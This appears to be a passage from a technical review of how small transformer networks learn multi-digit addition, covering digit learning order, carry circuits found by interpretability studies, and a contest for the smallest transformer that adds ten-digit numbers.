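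To explain the sudden jump, Lee and colleagues compare learning addition to filling in a table. Every entry in an addition table is a row value plus a column value, so a fairly small number of entries determines all the rest. On two-digit sums, a simple table-filling algorithm and the network both began to succeed at around 1,500 examples. But when the researchers left 500 numbers out of the training data entirely, a network with reversed answers still got all the sums involving them right, which the algorithm can't do because it has no way to fill in an empty row.

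Part of the reversed format's advantage came from the dollar signs at each end of its examples, which the plain examples lacked. When Lee and colleagues added dollar signs to the plain format, its accuracy rose from 88.17% to 97.76%. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length worked equally well. The reversed format still needed fewer examples, but with 10,000 examples its accuracy was only about two percentage points higher.

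The plain format's errors support the same conclusion. The network got 97.0% of sums right when both operands had three digits, 61.2% when the second had only two, and 27.8% when it added a one-digit number to a two-digit one. Trouble with numbers of different lengths is a likelier explanation than trouble with carries, which would be expected to make the longer sums worse. In the plain format, the network has to determine how long the answer will be before it can write the first digit, whereas in the reversed format the first digit is always the units.

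### Learning the highest digit first

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a network of the same size as Lee and colleagues' on sums of four numbers below 1,000, such as 349+102+382+907=1740, and tracked the error in each digit of the answer. The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. This order was the same in the plain format and the reversed one, where the answer above becomes 0471, even though reversing the answer should make the school method of starting with the units available. The network learned faster overall in the plain format, where it learned the tens digit by about step 25,000 and the units digit by about step 40,000.

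The shortcut for carries also works with four numbers, but it is slightly more complicated. If the operand digits in a column add up to s and the written digit is d, the carry out is (s − d)/10 rounded up, which ranges from 0 to 3. The units digits above add up to 20 and the written digit is 0, so the carry is 2. The network could therefore have used a local procedure, but it would have had to start with the units digit, which is hard to learn.

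Zhao and colleagues explain why with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log[ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]

Zhao and colleagues prove that a single operand digit has no mutual information with any digit of the answer except the highest. Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. If one operand's hundreds digit is 9 instead of 0, the total is 900 higher, so knowing that digit helps you predict the answer's thousands digit. But if you know only that one operand's units digit is 7, the other units digits are still random, so the answer is equally likely to end in any digit.

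An operand digit becomes informative about the answer digit in its column once the carry out of that column is known. For example, when 7 is added to an unknown digit, the result ends in 7, 8 or 9 if there is no carry, and in a digit from 0 to 6 if there is one. In symbols, I(aᵢ; eᵢ | carry out of column i) > 0, where aᵢ is an operand digit and eᵢ is the answer digit in the same column.

This suggests that the network learns the digits in order, from the thousands down to the units. The thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column, so a network that can predict it can start learning the hundreds digit. Getting the hundreds digit exactly right requires the carry out of the tens column, and so on down to the units. Zhao and colleagues calculated the same quantities from the network's predicted probabilities during training. The loss fell sharply each time the quantity for another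 digit reached its value in the data. They acknowledge that this doesn't show how, or whether, the network represents carries internally.

The network's wrong answers were also close to the right ones, which is another sign of the same order. Early in training, the differences between the predicted and true totals formed a rough bell curve centred on zero that narrowed as training went on. The network behaved like an estimator that gradually becomes exact, even though the loss treats digits as unrelated labels and does not reward closeness.

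Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found something similar in even smaller transformers, which learned to predict the final carry in multi-digit addition while the loss was still on a plateau. In their main task, which was simpler, the network read a list of 16 numbers, copied the first and then gave the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It learned to copy the first number early, but learned the sums only after a plateau.

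Most of that delay seems to have come from the network learning which numbers to combine. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to the correct positions by ten from the start, the network learned faster. Giving a new network the embeddings and attention weights of a trained one removed the plateau, but giving it a trained feed-forward layer did not. This fits the mutual-information account, since attending to only one of the two numbers in a modular sum doesn't help the network.

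### Removing the signal from the highest digit

If the lower digits depend on the higher ones during training, then spoiling a high digit should stop the network from learning those below it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on reversed answers by replacing one digit of every training answer with a random one:

| Digit replaced | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Thousands | None of the other digits |
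| Hundreds | The tens digit only partly (error above 20%), the units digit not at all |
| Tens | All the other digits |
| Units | All the other digits |

Random targets also add noise, which might have disrupted training by itself. The researchers therefore ran another test, in which all the answers were correct but the loss ignored the thousands digit. After 800,000 steps, the error rates for the other three digits were still near 90%, which is chance. The school method doesn't explain this result, because in a reversed answer the thousands digit comes last and no other digit depends on it. Predicting the thousands digit could therefore only have helped the model learn the others during training.

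The third row of the table weakens this account. If each digit strictly depended on the one above it, random tens digits should have prevented the network from learning the units, but they didn't. Random digits also did less harm in the plain format, where random hundreds digits only delayed learning of the tens to about step 125,000 and the units to about step 200,000.

Zhao and colleagues found the same order with other random seeds, with two other arrangements of the answer's digits, with the operands' digits reversed, in networks of up to 100 million weights, and in a pretrained billion-weight model that they fine-tuned on the task. A network with bidirectional attention was a partial exception, because its units digit eventually overtook the tens. With two other ways of encoding position, the network had not learned the units digit after more than two million steps. The order also depends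 on the task. Networks trained to multiply a long number by a single digit learned from both ends at once.

Step supervision made training much faster but didn't produce the school order either. One scratchpad grouped the digits by place value before giving the answer. For 349+102+382+907, the hundreds group would be 100(3+1+3+9). This cut training from about 60,000 steps to 10,000, but the network still learned the digits from highest to lowest. Another scratchpad also wrote out the three column totals, here 16, 12 and 20, and cut training to 1,000 steps. The network still learned the thousands digit first, then the others almost together.

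### Why reversing helped in one study and not in the other

Lee and colleagues found that reversed answers make addition easier to learn, and Zhao and colleagues found that they make it slower. The two experiments used nearly the same network but differed in most other respects:

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Two numbers of up to three digits | Four numbers of up to three digits |
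| Training examples | Usually 10,000 or fewer | One million |
| Choice of examples | Balanced by length and number of carries | Uniformly random |
| Input | Many examples packed together | One example at a time |
| Main measure | Accuracy for a given number of examples | Error in each digit as training proceeds |

The two experiments largely measured different things, and a format can need fewer examples but more training steps. Lee and colleagues' network saw each of its 10,000 examples more than 2,000 times, so the main limit was how much it could infer from a small sample. Zhao and colleagues' network had seen each example about 20 times when it mastered the units digit in the plain format, and the limit was how long it took to find a procedure.

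Some of the other differences matter less. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiment with packed examples, and the network still learned the highest digit first. They saw the same order with two numbers instead of four, in both formats. Lee and colleagues didn't report the order in which their networks learned the digits, so their results don't contradict this.

The number of operands is the most plausible reason for the difference in speed. A network that starts with the units digit has to learn 100 digit combinations when it adds two numbers, but 10,000 when it adds four. In the plain format, the network can use the digits it has already written to narrow down the total of the units digits. When it writes the last digit of 1740, for example, it has already written 174. The tens digits of the operands add up to 12 and the tens digit of the answer is 4, so the units must have carried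 2, which means their total is between 20 and 29. In the reversed format, the network writes the units digit first, so it has no earlier digits to use. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Both findings are also compatible with the probes of Baeumel and colleagues, who examined trained networks and not the order in which they learned. In the reversed format, a network can learn to predict the highest digit early in training and still not compute it at the "=" sign, because it outputs that digit last.

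### Unusual sums, and mixing errors in sorting

For addition, learning the digits in this order seems to do little lasting harm. Zhao and colleagues took reversed-answer networks that scored above 97% on ordinary test problems and gave them sums with the largest possible carry in every column, such as 999+999. Networks trained to add two numbers got 99.99% right, those trained to add three got 99.48%, and those trained to add four got 95.17%. The two-number and three-number networks did slightly worse on totals within two of a multiple of 1,000, getting 98.03% and 97.22% right.

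The same researchers found clearer damage in tasks where one rule should apply only if another doesn't settle the answer. To compare two four-digit numbers, for example, you look at the hundreds digits only if the thousands digits are equal. A network trained on this task first learned to compare pairs like 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the thousands digit. At around step 200 it got worse at these pairs, apparently because it was learning to answer "=" when digits match, and three of their four digits match. It recovered later in training.

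In sorting, the conflict didn't fully go away. The networks had to put four numbers of three or four digits in order. They learned the lengths of the numbers first, and then the rules for the different digit positions mostly in parallel. Early on, they often applied a digit rule where length should have decided. For example, the answer for 2774, 524, 996 and 875 should start with 524, but the network would start with the 2 of 2774. At step 150, it made this mistake in 78% of such problems.

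Later the network made what Zhao and colleagues call mixing errors, in which the output contains numbers that weren't in the input. For instance, it might sort 6589 and 6682 as 6582 and 6689, swapping the last digits. The smaller number, 6589, has the smaller second digit but the larger last digit. On problems with this kind of conflict, the network made mixing errors 6.63% of the time. When the smaller number had the smaller digit in both positions, as in 6582 and 6689, the rate was 3.61%. The network's error rate on ordinary test problems was 1.7%.

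The network seems to mix up which number it is copying when both have the same second-to-last digit. If 6682 becomes 6672, so that the third digits are no longer both 8, the mixing errors disappear. If it becomes 7682, so that the first digits differ, the rate falls to 3.61%. Errors in which the network wrote the same ending twice disappeared during training, but swapped endings remained at the end in about 6% of the conflicting problems.

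## Adding multi-digit numbers: the carry circuit

A network that writes the highest digit of a sum first has to work out whether the lower columns will produce a carry before it writes their digits. Quirke and Barez analyzed a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers this way but fails when a carry must pass through several columns. Quirke and colleagues later trained slightly deeper networks, many of which almost never fail.

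### One layer and three columns

The one-layer network always writes six answer digits, with a leading zero if necessary, and works out each one separately. When Quirke and Barez removed all three attention heads at a single position, usually only the next answer digit was wrong. At the position after the "=" sign, for example, 97 of the wrong answers had an error only in the ten-thousands digit, while the next most common error pattern occurred 7 times.

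To write the thousands digit, the heads read three neighbouring columns:

- The third head adds the two thousands digits and drops any carry, which leaves ten possible values.
- The second head finds out whether the hundreds column stops a carry, passes one on or creates one.
- The first head finds out whether the tens column creates a carry.

That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and the feed-forward layer is large enough to store the correct digit for each. Quirke and Barez believe it does this but did not test it. For the next answer digit, every head moves one column to the right.

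The network therefore adds a carry to a column if the column to its right sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to exactly 9 and the next one to the right sums to 10 or more. This rule works for 45+55=100. It fails for 445+555=1000, where the carry starts in the units and the tens and hundreds both sum to 9. For the thousands digit, the rule only checks the hundreds and tens, so it misses the carry and outputs 0.

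A carry crosses a column when that column sums to 9 and passes the carry on. The rule fails whenever a carry has to cross two or more columns, which happens in 1.35% of random five-digit sums. Quirke and colleagues later trained a one-layer network for comparison, and it failed on 12,621 of a million questions, or 1.26%. They give 0901 as its answer to 555+446, which would mean that a carry can't cross even one column. But a network with that fault would get about 17% of random sums wrong, so the original description fits the error rate much better.

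### How rare long carry chains are

The figure of 1.35% follows from the shares of digit pairs given earlier. A column creates a carry with probability 0.45 and sums to 9 with probability 0.1. For a carry to cross at least r columns, one column has to create it and the next r columns to the left all have to sum to 9. In an n-digit sum, such a run can start in any of n − r columns, so the expected number of runs per sum is

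(n − r) × 0.45 × 0.1ʳ

For five digits and r=2, this is 3 × 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0135. For ten digits and r=5, it is 5 × 0.45 × 0.00001, or about one in 44,000. A test set of 10,000 random sums would contain roughly this many with long chains:

| Columns that a carry crosses | Five-digit sums | Ten-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 135 | 357 |
| 3 or more | 9 | 31 |
| 4 or more | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| 5 or more | Impossible | 0.2 |
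| 9 | Impossible | 0.0000045 |

A network that adds ten-digit numbers could fail whenever a carry has to cross five or more columns and still have about an 80% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random sums.

Random training data has the same gap. Quirke and colleagues trained one of their ten-digit addition networks on 40,000 batches of 64 sums, or 2.56 million sums in all. If the digits had been uniformly random, about 58 of those sums would have had a carry that crossed five or more columns, and the chance that even one carry crossed all nine would have been about 0.1%. A network trained on such data would have to learn the general rule from shorter chains.

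In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer networks on five-digit sums with uniformly random digits and tested them on 10,000 new sums. The network with one attention head got 89.1% right. Accuracy rose to 98.7% with two heads, 99.9% with three, and 100% with four or more.

A network that failed only on carries crossing two or more columns would score 98.65%, and one that failed only on carries crossing three or more would score 99.91%. These are almost exactly the scores of the networks with two and three heads, which suggests that each extra head let a carry travel one column further. The match may be a coincidence, because other errors would also lower the scores. The perfect score with four heads doesn't show whether that network can carry across four columns, because fewer than half of such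 tests would include a sum that requires it.

Qiu and colleagues also tracked the order of learning. Within each digit, the network learned plain digit sums first, then single carries. Carries that cross a column were the noisiest to learn. Quirke and Barez had found much the same. But Qiu and colleagues' network learned the units digit much faster than the others, whereas Zhao and colleagues' networks learned it last. Qiu and colleagues explain their result by noting that the units digit never receives a carry. Their network had one layer and Zhao and colleagues' had six, which may matter, but neither study tested this.

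### Why a second layer helps

Quirke and Barez had already added extra carry chains to their training data, so a shortage of examples can't be the only reason the one-layer network fails on them. In an earlier version of the later paper, Quirke and colleagues list other remedies that failed. Adding even more chains made training faster but did not lower the loss. Using four or five heads didn't help, and neither did replacing "=" with "equals", which gave the network more positions to work with before the first answer digit. A second layer with only two heads wasn't enough either. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads.

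The structure of a one-layer network explains much of this. Its heads read the token embeddings before any other layer has processed them, so anything the network computes at one position can affect only the token it predicts there. The network would therefore have had no way to use carries it worked out while still reading the second number, which Quirke and Barez write that it could have done but did not. Extra positions don't help for the same reason. In a two-layer network, the first layer can work out what a column does with a carry and leave the result in the residual stream, where heads in the second layer can read it.

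Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Most had two or three layers and three or four heads. The loss covered only the answer, and the training data contained many extra carry chains and the subtraction equivalents. Most networks finished training in under an hour on one graphics processor.

Of the 46 networks, 29 failed on fewer than ten of a million test questions, the paper's standard for 99.999% accuracy. One two-layer, five-digit network had no failures after 15,000 training steps. The one-layer network had 12,621 failures after training for twice as long.

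Only about two in a million random ten-digit sums have a carry that crosses six or more columns, so even a million random questions would include very few of them. Quirke and colleagues therefore also wrote test questions by hand to cover the rare cases and kept them out of the training data. Their networks can solve sums like 5555555555+4444444448, in which a carry crosses nine columns, as happens in only about one random ten-digit sum in two billion.

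### The algorithm, from left to right

Quirke and colleagues worked out an algorithm from the trained networks and then tested the networks against it. It has three steps.

Let a(n) and b(n) be the two digits in column n, counting from the right with the units as column 0. Each column has a value t(n), which is 0 if the column stops a carry, 1 if it creates one, and U, for uncertain, if its digits sum to 9, since it then produces a carry only if it receives one. The units column never receives a carry, so t(0) is 0 when its digits sum to 9.

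**Resolve the uncertain columns.** A function called TriAdd combines the value X of a column, or of several neighbouring columns, with the value Y of the column to its right:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

Applying it repeatedly from left to right gives the first value that isn't U. The resolved carry v(n) is the result of applying it from column n through the units column. The units column's value is always 0 or 1, so v(n) is too.

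**Write the digits.** The leading digit of the answer is the resolved carry out of the highest column. Every other digit is

(a(n) + b(n) + v(n−1)) mod 10

except the units digit, which has no carry to add.

In 44445+55556=100001, the units create a carry and it crosses all four of the other columns:

| Column | Digits | t | Combined value so far, from the left | Carry coming in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
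| Ten-thousands | 4+5 | U | U | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 4+5 | U | U | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4+5 | U | U | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 4+5 | U | U | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 5+6 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |

The combined value stays uncertain until the last digit of the question, the 6. It then becomes 1, which is the leading digit of the answer. Each of the four middle columns sums to 9 + 1 = 10, so its answer digit is 0, and the units digit is 1. If the last digit of the question were 4 instead of 6, the units would sum to 9, every carry would be 0, and all six digits of the answer would change, giving 099999.

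The one-layer rule would give 099001 here. It checks enough digits to find the carry for the hundreds and tens, but not for the three digits before them.

Engineers use the same idea in hardware. In a simple adding circuit, each column waits for the carry from the column before it. *On the Design and Analysis of Quaternary Serial and Parallel Adders* (2010) describes a faster circuit that labels each column by whether it generates a carry or would propagate one, so it can work out all the carries at once. A transformer that starts with the highest digit also can't wait for the carries from the lower columns.

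### Do the networks use this algorithm?

Quirke and colleagues first searched each network automatically for the parts that the algorithm requires. The search treats each attention head or feed-forward layer at one token position as a separate node. A node counts as computing t(2), for example, only if it attends to the two hundreds digits and comes before any node that uses the result. Its activity should also fall into three clusters, one for each of the values 0, 1 and U. The six-digit network has to meet more than 30 such conditions. The researchers then removed each candidate node to check that the expected answers went wrong.

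All 27 accurate networks that can add contained a complete set of these parts. (The other two accurate networks only subtract.) To check that the parts are enough, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit network and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The network kept 94% of its original accuracy. When they kept 48 random nodes instead, it got nothing right. A harsher test replaced the other nodes' output with their output on other questions. This left 62% of the accuracy, so some of the discarded nodes probably matter too.

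Finding a part that classifies columns doesn't show that the network combines them across a long chain, so Quirke and colleagues tested the resolved carry with activation patching on four networks, two for addition and two for both operations. When they swapped in a state that differed only in the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depends on that carry changed. When the swapped state had the same carry, the digit stayed the same. They also moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, and the answer digit switched abruptly, as you'd expect if the network treats a carry as either present or absent.

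These tests support the algorithm's steps better than its timing. The written algorithm determines every carry by the time the network reaches the "=" sign. The trained networks compute each column's own carry signal early, as a yes or no, but combine the signals across columns only where they need the result for an answer digit. This delay is two tokens in networks for five or six digits and three tokens in those for eight.

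The networks go back to the digits of each column when its turn comes, even where a usable result already exists. In one five-digit network, a head that helps to write the hundreds digit recomputes the tens column's carry from the original digits. It uses the value stored earlier only when a carry from the units makes a difference. The researchers had expected to find a neater algorithm, described in an earlier version of the paper, that would store each column's total as a number from 0 to 18, resolve everything at the "=" sign and have all the answer digits ready at once.

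Quirke and colleagues suggest that this reflects the order of learning. The network learns the simple carry rule early, and that rule is right about 90% of the time. Later training adds a correction for the remaining cases, but there is no pressure to simplify the rest of the circuit. This fits the minimal computation hypothesis of Baeumel and colleagues, because the loss at the "=" sign depends only on the prediction of the next token.

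The accurate networks also differ from one another in ways that don't affect their answers. Different heads do the same job in different networks, and some networks use two heads for a digit sum where others use one. Some calculate a plain "10 or more" signal for a column, although the three-way value makes it redundant. Several heads deliver a carry in parallel, so no single node is essential for delivering it.

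### Subtraction with the same parts

Borrows in subtraction work in nearly the same way as carries in addition. A column borrows from the column to its left if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, and doesn't borrow if its upper digit is larger. If the two digits are equal, the column borrows only if the column to its right borrows from it. Of the 100 digit pairs, 45 always borrow, 45 never do, and 10 depend on the column to the right. The shares are the same for carries, so with random digits, long borrow chains are as rare as long carry chains.

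The extra difficulty is the plus or minus sign, which the networks write before the digits and which depends on which number is larger. In 325−329, the hundreds are equal, the tens are equal and the units need to borrow. The resolved borrow at the top is therefore 1, so the answer is negative. The network then has to subtract the other way round, 9−5 instead of 5−9, to get −004. In 325−129, the hundreds digits alone show that the first number is larger, and the answer is +196. After writing the sign, the networks refer back to it instead of repeating the comparison.

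A network that both adds and subtracts uses many of the same nodes for both. Given the digits 7 and 4, a single node can produce 1 (the last digit of 7+4), 3 (7−4) and 7 (the last digit of 4−7 with a borrow). Other heads read the operator and the sign of the answer, which Quirke and colleagues think the feed-forward layers use to select the right result.

Researchers tested whether a network can build on an existing circuit by copying the weights of an accurate addition network into a larger one, then training the larger one on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the 14 networks trained this way soon became accurate at both operations. In one six-digit network, 39 of the 48 copied nodes were used for more than one kind of question. Networks trained on both operations from scratch also used the same nodes for several kinds of question, so the copying doesn't cause the sharing.

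The copied weights had to be free to change during training for the network to subtract accurately. In one run, the researchers reset the copied heads and feed-forward layers to their original values every 100 steps, and the network failed on 3,120 subtractions per million. The seven comparable networks in the same table whose weights could change freely failed on seven or fewer per million.

The evidence for subtraction is weaker than for addition. Most of the networks trained only on subtraction fell short of the accuracy threshold, and one for ten digits got 6,672 questions per million wrong. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the nodes they had identified in a six-digit mixed network, it retained 89% of its accuracy on addition but only about 50% on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative one. They traced the shortfall to gaps in their map of that network.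 They also found that the network uses a crude shortcut for the sign, starting as soon as it has read the first digit of the question. If that digit is an 8 or a 9, the answer is more likely to be positive, and the network relies on this even though it is sometimes wrong.

### Carrying in other small networks

Kruthoff found a similar division of labour in a different kind of transformer. In these two-layer networks, every position can attend to every other, and the network predicts all the answer digits at once from three "=" signs, so it can't use one answer digit to predict the next. The task was three-digit addition with totals below 1,000, and the networks trained on 30% of the 500,500 examples. All six two-layer networks got every sum right, but one-layer networks did not.

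The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones, with 9 as a special case. In the second layer, one attention head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, helps determine which columns receive a carry. The last feed-forward layer then adds the 1 to those columns.

The ablations separate these two jobs. Without the last feed-forward layer, the networks still got at least 90% of digits right in sums with no carries. They got only 14% of hundreds digits right when the tens should have carried, but adding 1 to the output by hand corrected the other 86%. Without the decision head, the networks still got the digits that needed a carry right, but made mistakes in columns that should not have received one. In sums with no carries, the hundreds digit was right about half the time and one too high the rest.

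Kruthoff found the same arrangement in a network for four-digit sums and in small networks that write one digit at a time. However, these tasks provide little evidence about long carry chains, because a carry can cross only the tens column when three-digit numbers total less than 1,000, and at most two columns when four-digit numbers total less than 10,000.

The arrangement did not extend to longer numbers by itself. Networks trained on three-digit sums, with space for six digits, got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. In one run, accuracy reached about 20% halfway through training and then dropped to 2% as the attention patterns for the unused columns deteriorated. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 training examples raised the final accuracy to 93%. Kruthoff suspects that the extra examples preserve mechanisms that the network builds early and would otherwise lose.

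The attention patterns in these studies are unusually easy to read, partly because of the networks chosen. Quirke and Barez used three heads because networks with two or four separated the tasks less clearly, although they could also add. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two networks that solve the same two-digit sums. In the ordinary one, attention is spread over many tokens. The other is also trained with a penalty on unnecessary attention, and its pattern looks much like the school method. Its first layer attends to the two digits to be added, and its second attends to the carry only when there is one.

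## The smallest transformers that can add ten-digit numbers

A network that writes the lowest digit first doesn't have to look ahead for carries, so one layer can be enough. AdderBoard, a public contest that began in early 2026, shows how small such a network can be. Entrants try to build a transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with the fewest parameters, the individual numbers that make up a network's weights. The contest ranks hand-set and trained weights separately, which allows a rough comparison between what a transformer can represent and what training finds.

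### The contest

Papailiopoulos, who runs the board, began by giving two AI coding agents the same prompt, asking for the smallest trained transformer that could do the task with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other entrants, many of them also using AI agents, soon produced much smaller ones.

An entry has to get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The test script also includes ten edge cases, including the longest possible carry chains. The network must use self-attention and write its answer one digit at a time. The code that runs the network must also work for any other transformer, so the code can't pair up digits or pass a carry along. Entrants can choose any fixed input format, including reversed digits. A weight that the network uses in several places counts as one parameter, and fixed position codes don't count.

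In mid-April 2026 the smallest hand-set network on the board had 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one had 62. Two separate reports describe smaller networks that got all 10,010 test sums right. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), from March, describes a trained network with 57 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), from October, describes a hand-set one with 5, which Ganesan submitted to the board. An AI agent worked out its weights in eight minutes from the rules alone, so "hand-set" here means only that the weights were not trained.

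### An adder with five weights

Ganesan's network has one layer with two attention heads. Its input is the first number, a zero, the second number, another zero, and the part of the answer written so far, all with the lowest digit first. Digits in the same column are therefore 11 tokens apart from one number to the next. The position code is an angle that makes a full turn every 11 tokens, so all the digits in a column have the same angle.

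Each head attends almost entirely to tokens at one angle. Head A attends to the column that comes next and averages its two digits. Head B attends to the column that the network has just finished, where it finds two operand digits and one answer digit. It combines them as

(s − o)/3

where s is the sum of the operand digits and o is the answer digit. This is the shortcut that Lee and colleagues described, in which a column carries exactly when o is smaller than s. If the column produced no carry, the result is 0, or −1/3 if a carry came in. If it did produce one, the result is 10/3, or 3 if a carry came in. A threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases, and a steep sigmoid (a smooth step from 0 to 1) converts the result into a carry of 0 or 1.

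The output rule is the rotation formula from modular addition, with modulus 10 and a single frequency. The digits sit 36° apart on a circle. The network doubles head A's average to recover the column sum a+b, adds the carry, and scores each digit k:

score(k) = cos(36° × (a + b + carry − k))

The last digit of the total gets the highest score. One frequency is enough because the next-highest digits score only cos 36°, or 0.81, and the contest checks only which digit scores highest.

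To add 368+437=805, the network first writes 5 for 8+7. In the tens column, head B gives (15−5)/3, or about 3.33, which is above 1.5, so there is a carry. Head A gives (6+3)/2 = 4.5, which doubles to 9, and the carry makes 10. Since 10 × 36° is a full turn, 0 gets a score of 1 and the network writes 0. In the hundreds column, head B gives (9−0)/3 = 3, so there is another carry, although 6+3 would not have produced one without the carry from the units. A carry can cross any number of columns in this way.

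One of the two extra zeros provides an empty column below the units, which never carries, and the other provides an empty eleventh column, which receives the final carry. The five weights are the 36° angle, the factor of 2, the threshold, and two numbers that set how sharply the attention and the carry step respond.

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains one of the hand-built adders that don't work column by column. This 36-parameter design holds the whole sum as a single number. Its attention weights shrink tenfold from one digit to the next, which gives each digit its place value. The network writes the highest digit first. At each step it subtracts what it has already written and picks the largest digit that fits into the remainder. This requires at least 11 significant digits, but 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only about seven, so the network runs in double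 precision.

### MicroAdder, a trained network

Zarechnev built MicroAdder with help from Claude. It also has one layer and writes the lowest digit first, but it has only one head, and training finds its weights from a random start. The vector at each position contains five numbers, two for the digit and three for the position. The parameters are divided as follows:

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
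| Arc on which the ten digits lie | 3 |
| Positions of the "=" sign and the eleventh answer digit | 6 |
| Matching of positions in attention | 13 |
| Output of attention | 10 |
| First matrix of the feed-forward layer | 10 |
| One matrix used in three places | 10 |
| Normalisation (rescaling of the vectors) | 5 |
| Total | 57 |

The digits are equally spaced along an arc of a circle, so a radius, a starting angle and a step size determine all ten positions. In the trained network the arc spans 69.3°, or about 7.7° per digit. If the head gives equal weight to the two digits of a column, it produces their midpoint, whose direction depends only on their sum. The pizza algorithm also uses midpoints, but it has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, and no two digits are opposite each other on such a short arc. The arc also doesn't wrap around from 9 to 0, so later parts of the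 network have to handle the wraparound.

Matching columns share a fixed position code, as in Ganesan's design. The model rotates each query vector by a learned angle of 28° relative to the key vectors. This rotation makes the attention scores asymmetric, which the carry mechanism requires.

Two hidden units in the feed-forward layer detect the carry. With only one, the network got 60% of tokens right. It is less clear how a carry moves from column to column. Zarechnev's introduction describes look-ahead across the input digits, but a later section describes carries that pass through the digits already written. The second account fits better with a one-layer network that gets the longest carry chains right. Zarechnev infers the mechanism from the weights and reports no ablation or patching test that would settle which account is right.

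### From half the digits to whole answers

In a typical run, the share of correct digits climbs to 50–70% over the first 20,000 steps while exact match stays near zero. Sometime in the next 20,000 steps, exact match jumps to over 90% within a few thousand steps. It then swings between 50% and 100% before settling. The 57-parameter network made this jump at step 44,000 of a 60,000-step run, which took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

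The early scores are close to what a network would get by ignoring carries. On random ten-digit sums, adding each column modulo 10 gives about 55% of the answer's digits but only one complete answer in 400. So the network probably learns the column sums first, then makes the jump when it learns to carry. Its 57 weights can't store many ten-digit sums, so this isn't the delay that Power and colleagues found, in which a network had already fitted its training examples before it generalised. Zarechnev nevertheless calls the jump grokking and describes it as a shift from memorisation to generalisation.

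Long carry chains are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev added many carry-heavy sums early in training. In the first version, these made up 30% of the examples, and the training program removed them once the network got more than 90% of digits right. About one in ten random seeds succeeded with a 75-parameter network. Raising the share under that rule caused a loop in which accuracy rose, the program removed the carry-heavy sums, accuracy fell, and the program put them back. Zarechnev then started at 80% and reduced the share to zero on a fixed schedule. All three seeds succeeded with a 74-parameter network.

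At the old success rate of one in ten, three successes in a row would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance, so something in the new set-up probably helped. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra carries, because the share and the schedule changed together, the digits moved from an ellipse to a circle, and the 74-parameter network also needed a weight decay that dropped once the jump began. The comparison also doesn't show that the smaller networks train reliably. The project's code page, *MicroAdder* by evindor (Zarechnev's username), lists three working seeds for 74 parameters but only one each for 67 and 57. It also describes the paper as a weekend project.

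### What the gap between 5 and 57 measures

Zarechnev compares the trained network's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 in earlier hand-built adders. The trained network has 1.43 times as many parameters as the largest of these, and Zarechnev calls the difference the "discoverability gap", meaning the extra parameters needed to train without knowing the solution in advance. But the same network has 5.7 times as many parameters as the 10-parameter entry on the board in April and 11.4 times as many as Ganesan's network, so the size of the gap depends on which adder is used for comparison.

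Both records are only upper limits on the minimum size, since someone may find a smaller network in either category. Early in the contest, several entrants saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters. Later trained networks succeeded with less than a tenth as many, so that drop did not mark the smallest size that training can reach.

The parameter counts also depend on the rules. The 36-parameter design has 95 parameters if you count every non-zero weight, and its creator estimates that looser conventions could reduce the count to about 12. Its code, *TinyAdder*, also includes a nine-parameter version described there as pushing the rules. In a later session, Ganesan's agents cut their count from five to one by writing four weights into the program as constants. They disclosed this as a risk for reviewers, and a stricter count returned the total to five. Even the stricter count leaves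 out the period of 11, which is specific to ten-digit numbers, because it is part of the position code, which isn't counted. The investment firm Paradigm runs a separate contest on the same task, and its rules, in *About the Addition Competition*, also count frozen weights and most stored constants.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that training didn't find everything in MicroAdder. Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter design and reduced it in twelve steps, often by building in patterns found in the trained weights. When training put the digits on an ellipse that was within 0.5% of a circle, the next version used a circle. A learned position code turned out close to a regular spiral, so Zarechnev fixed it, and its four parameters no longer counted. Zarechnev also removed a matrix row that was nearly all zeros. People and AI agents did part of the search by changing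 the architecture and training again, and the count of 57 doesn't include what they learned.

Inspecting the trained weights didn't reveal every way to reduce the number of parameters. Two matrices were quite different when trained separately, yet the network still learned to add when it used a single matrix in both places. Sharing one set of normalisation weights failed in a network with 170 parameters but worked in one with 74.

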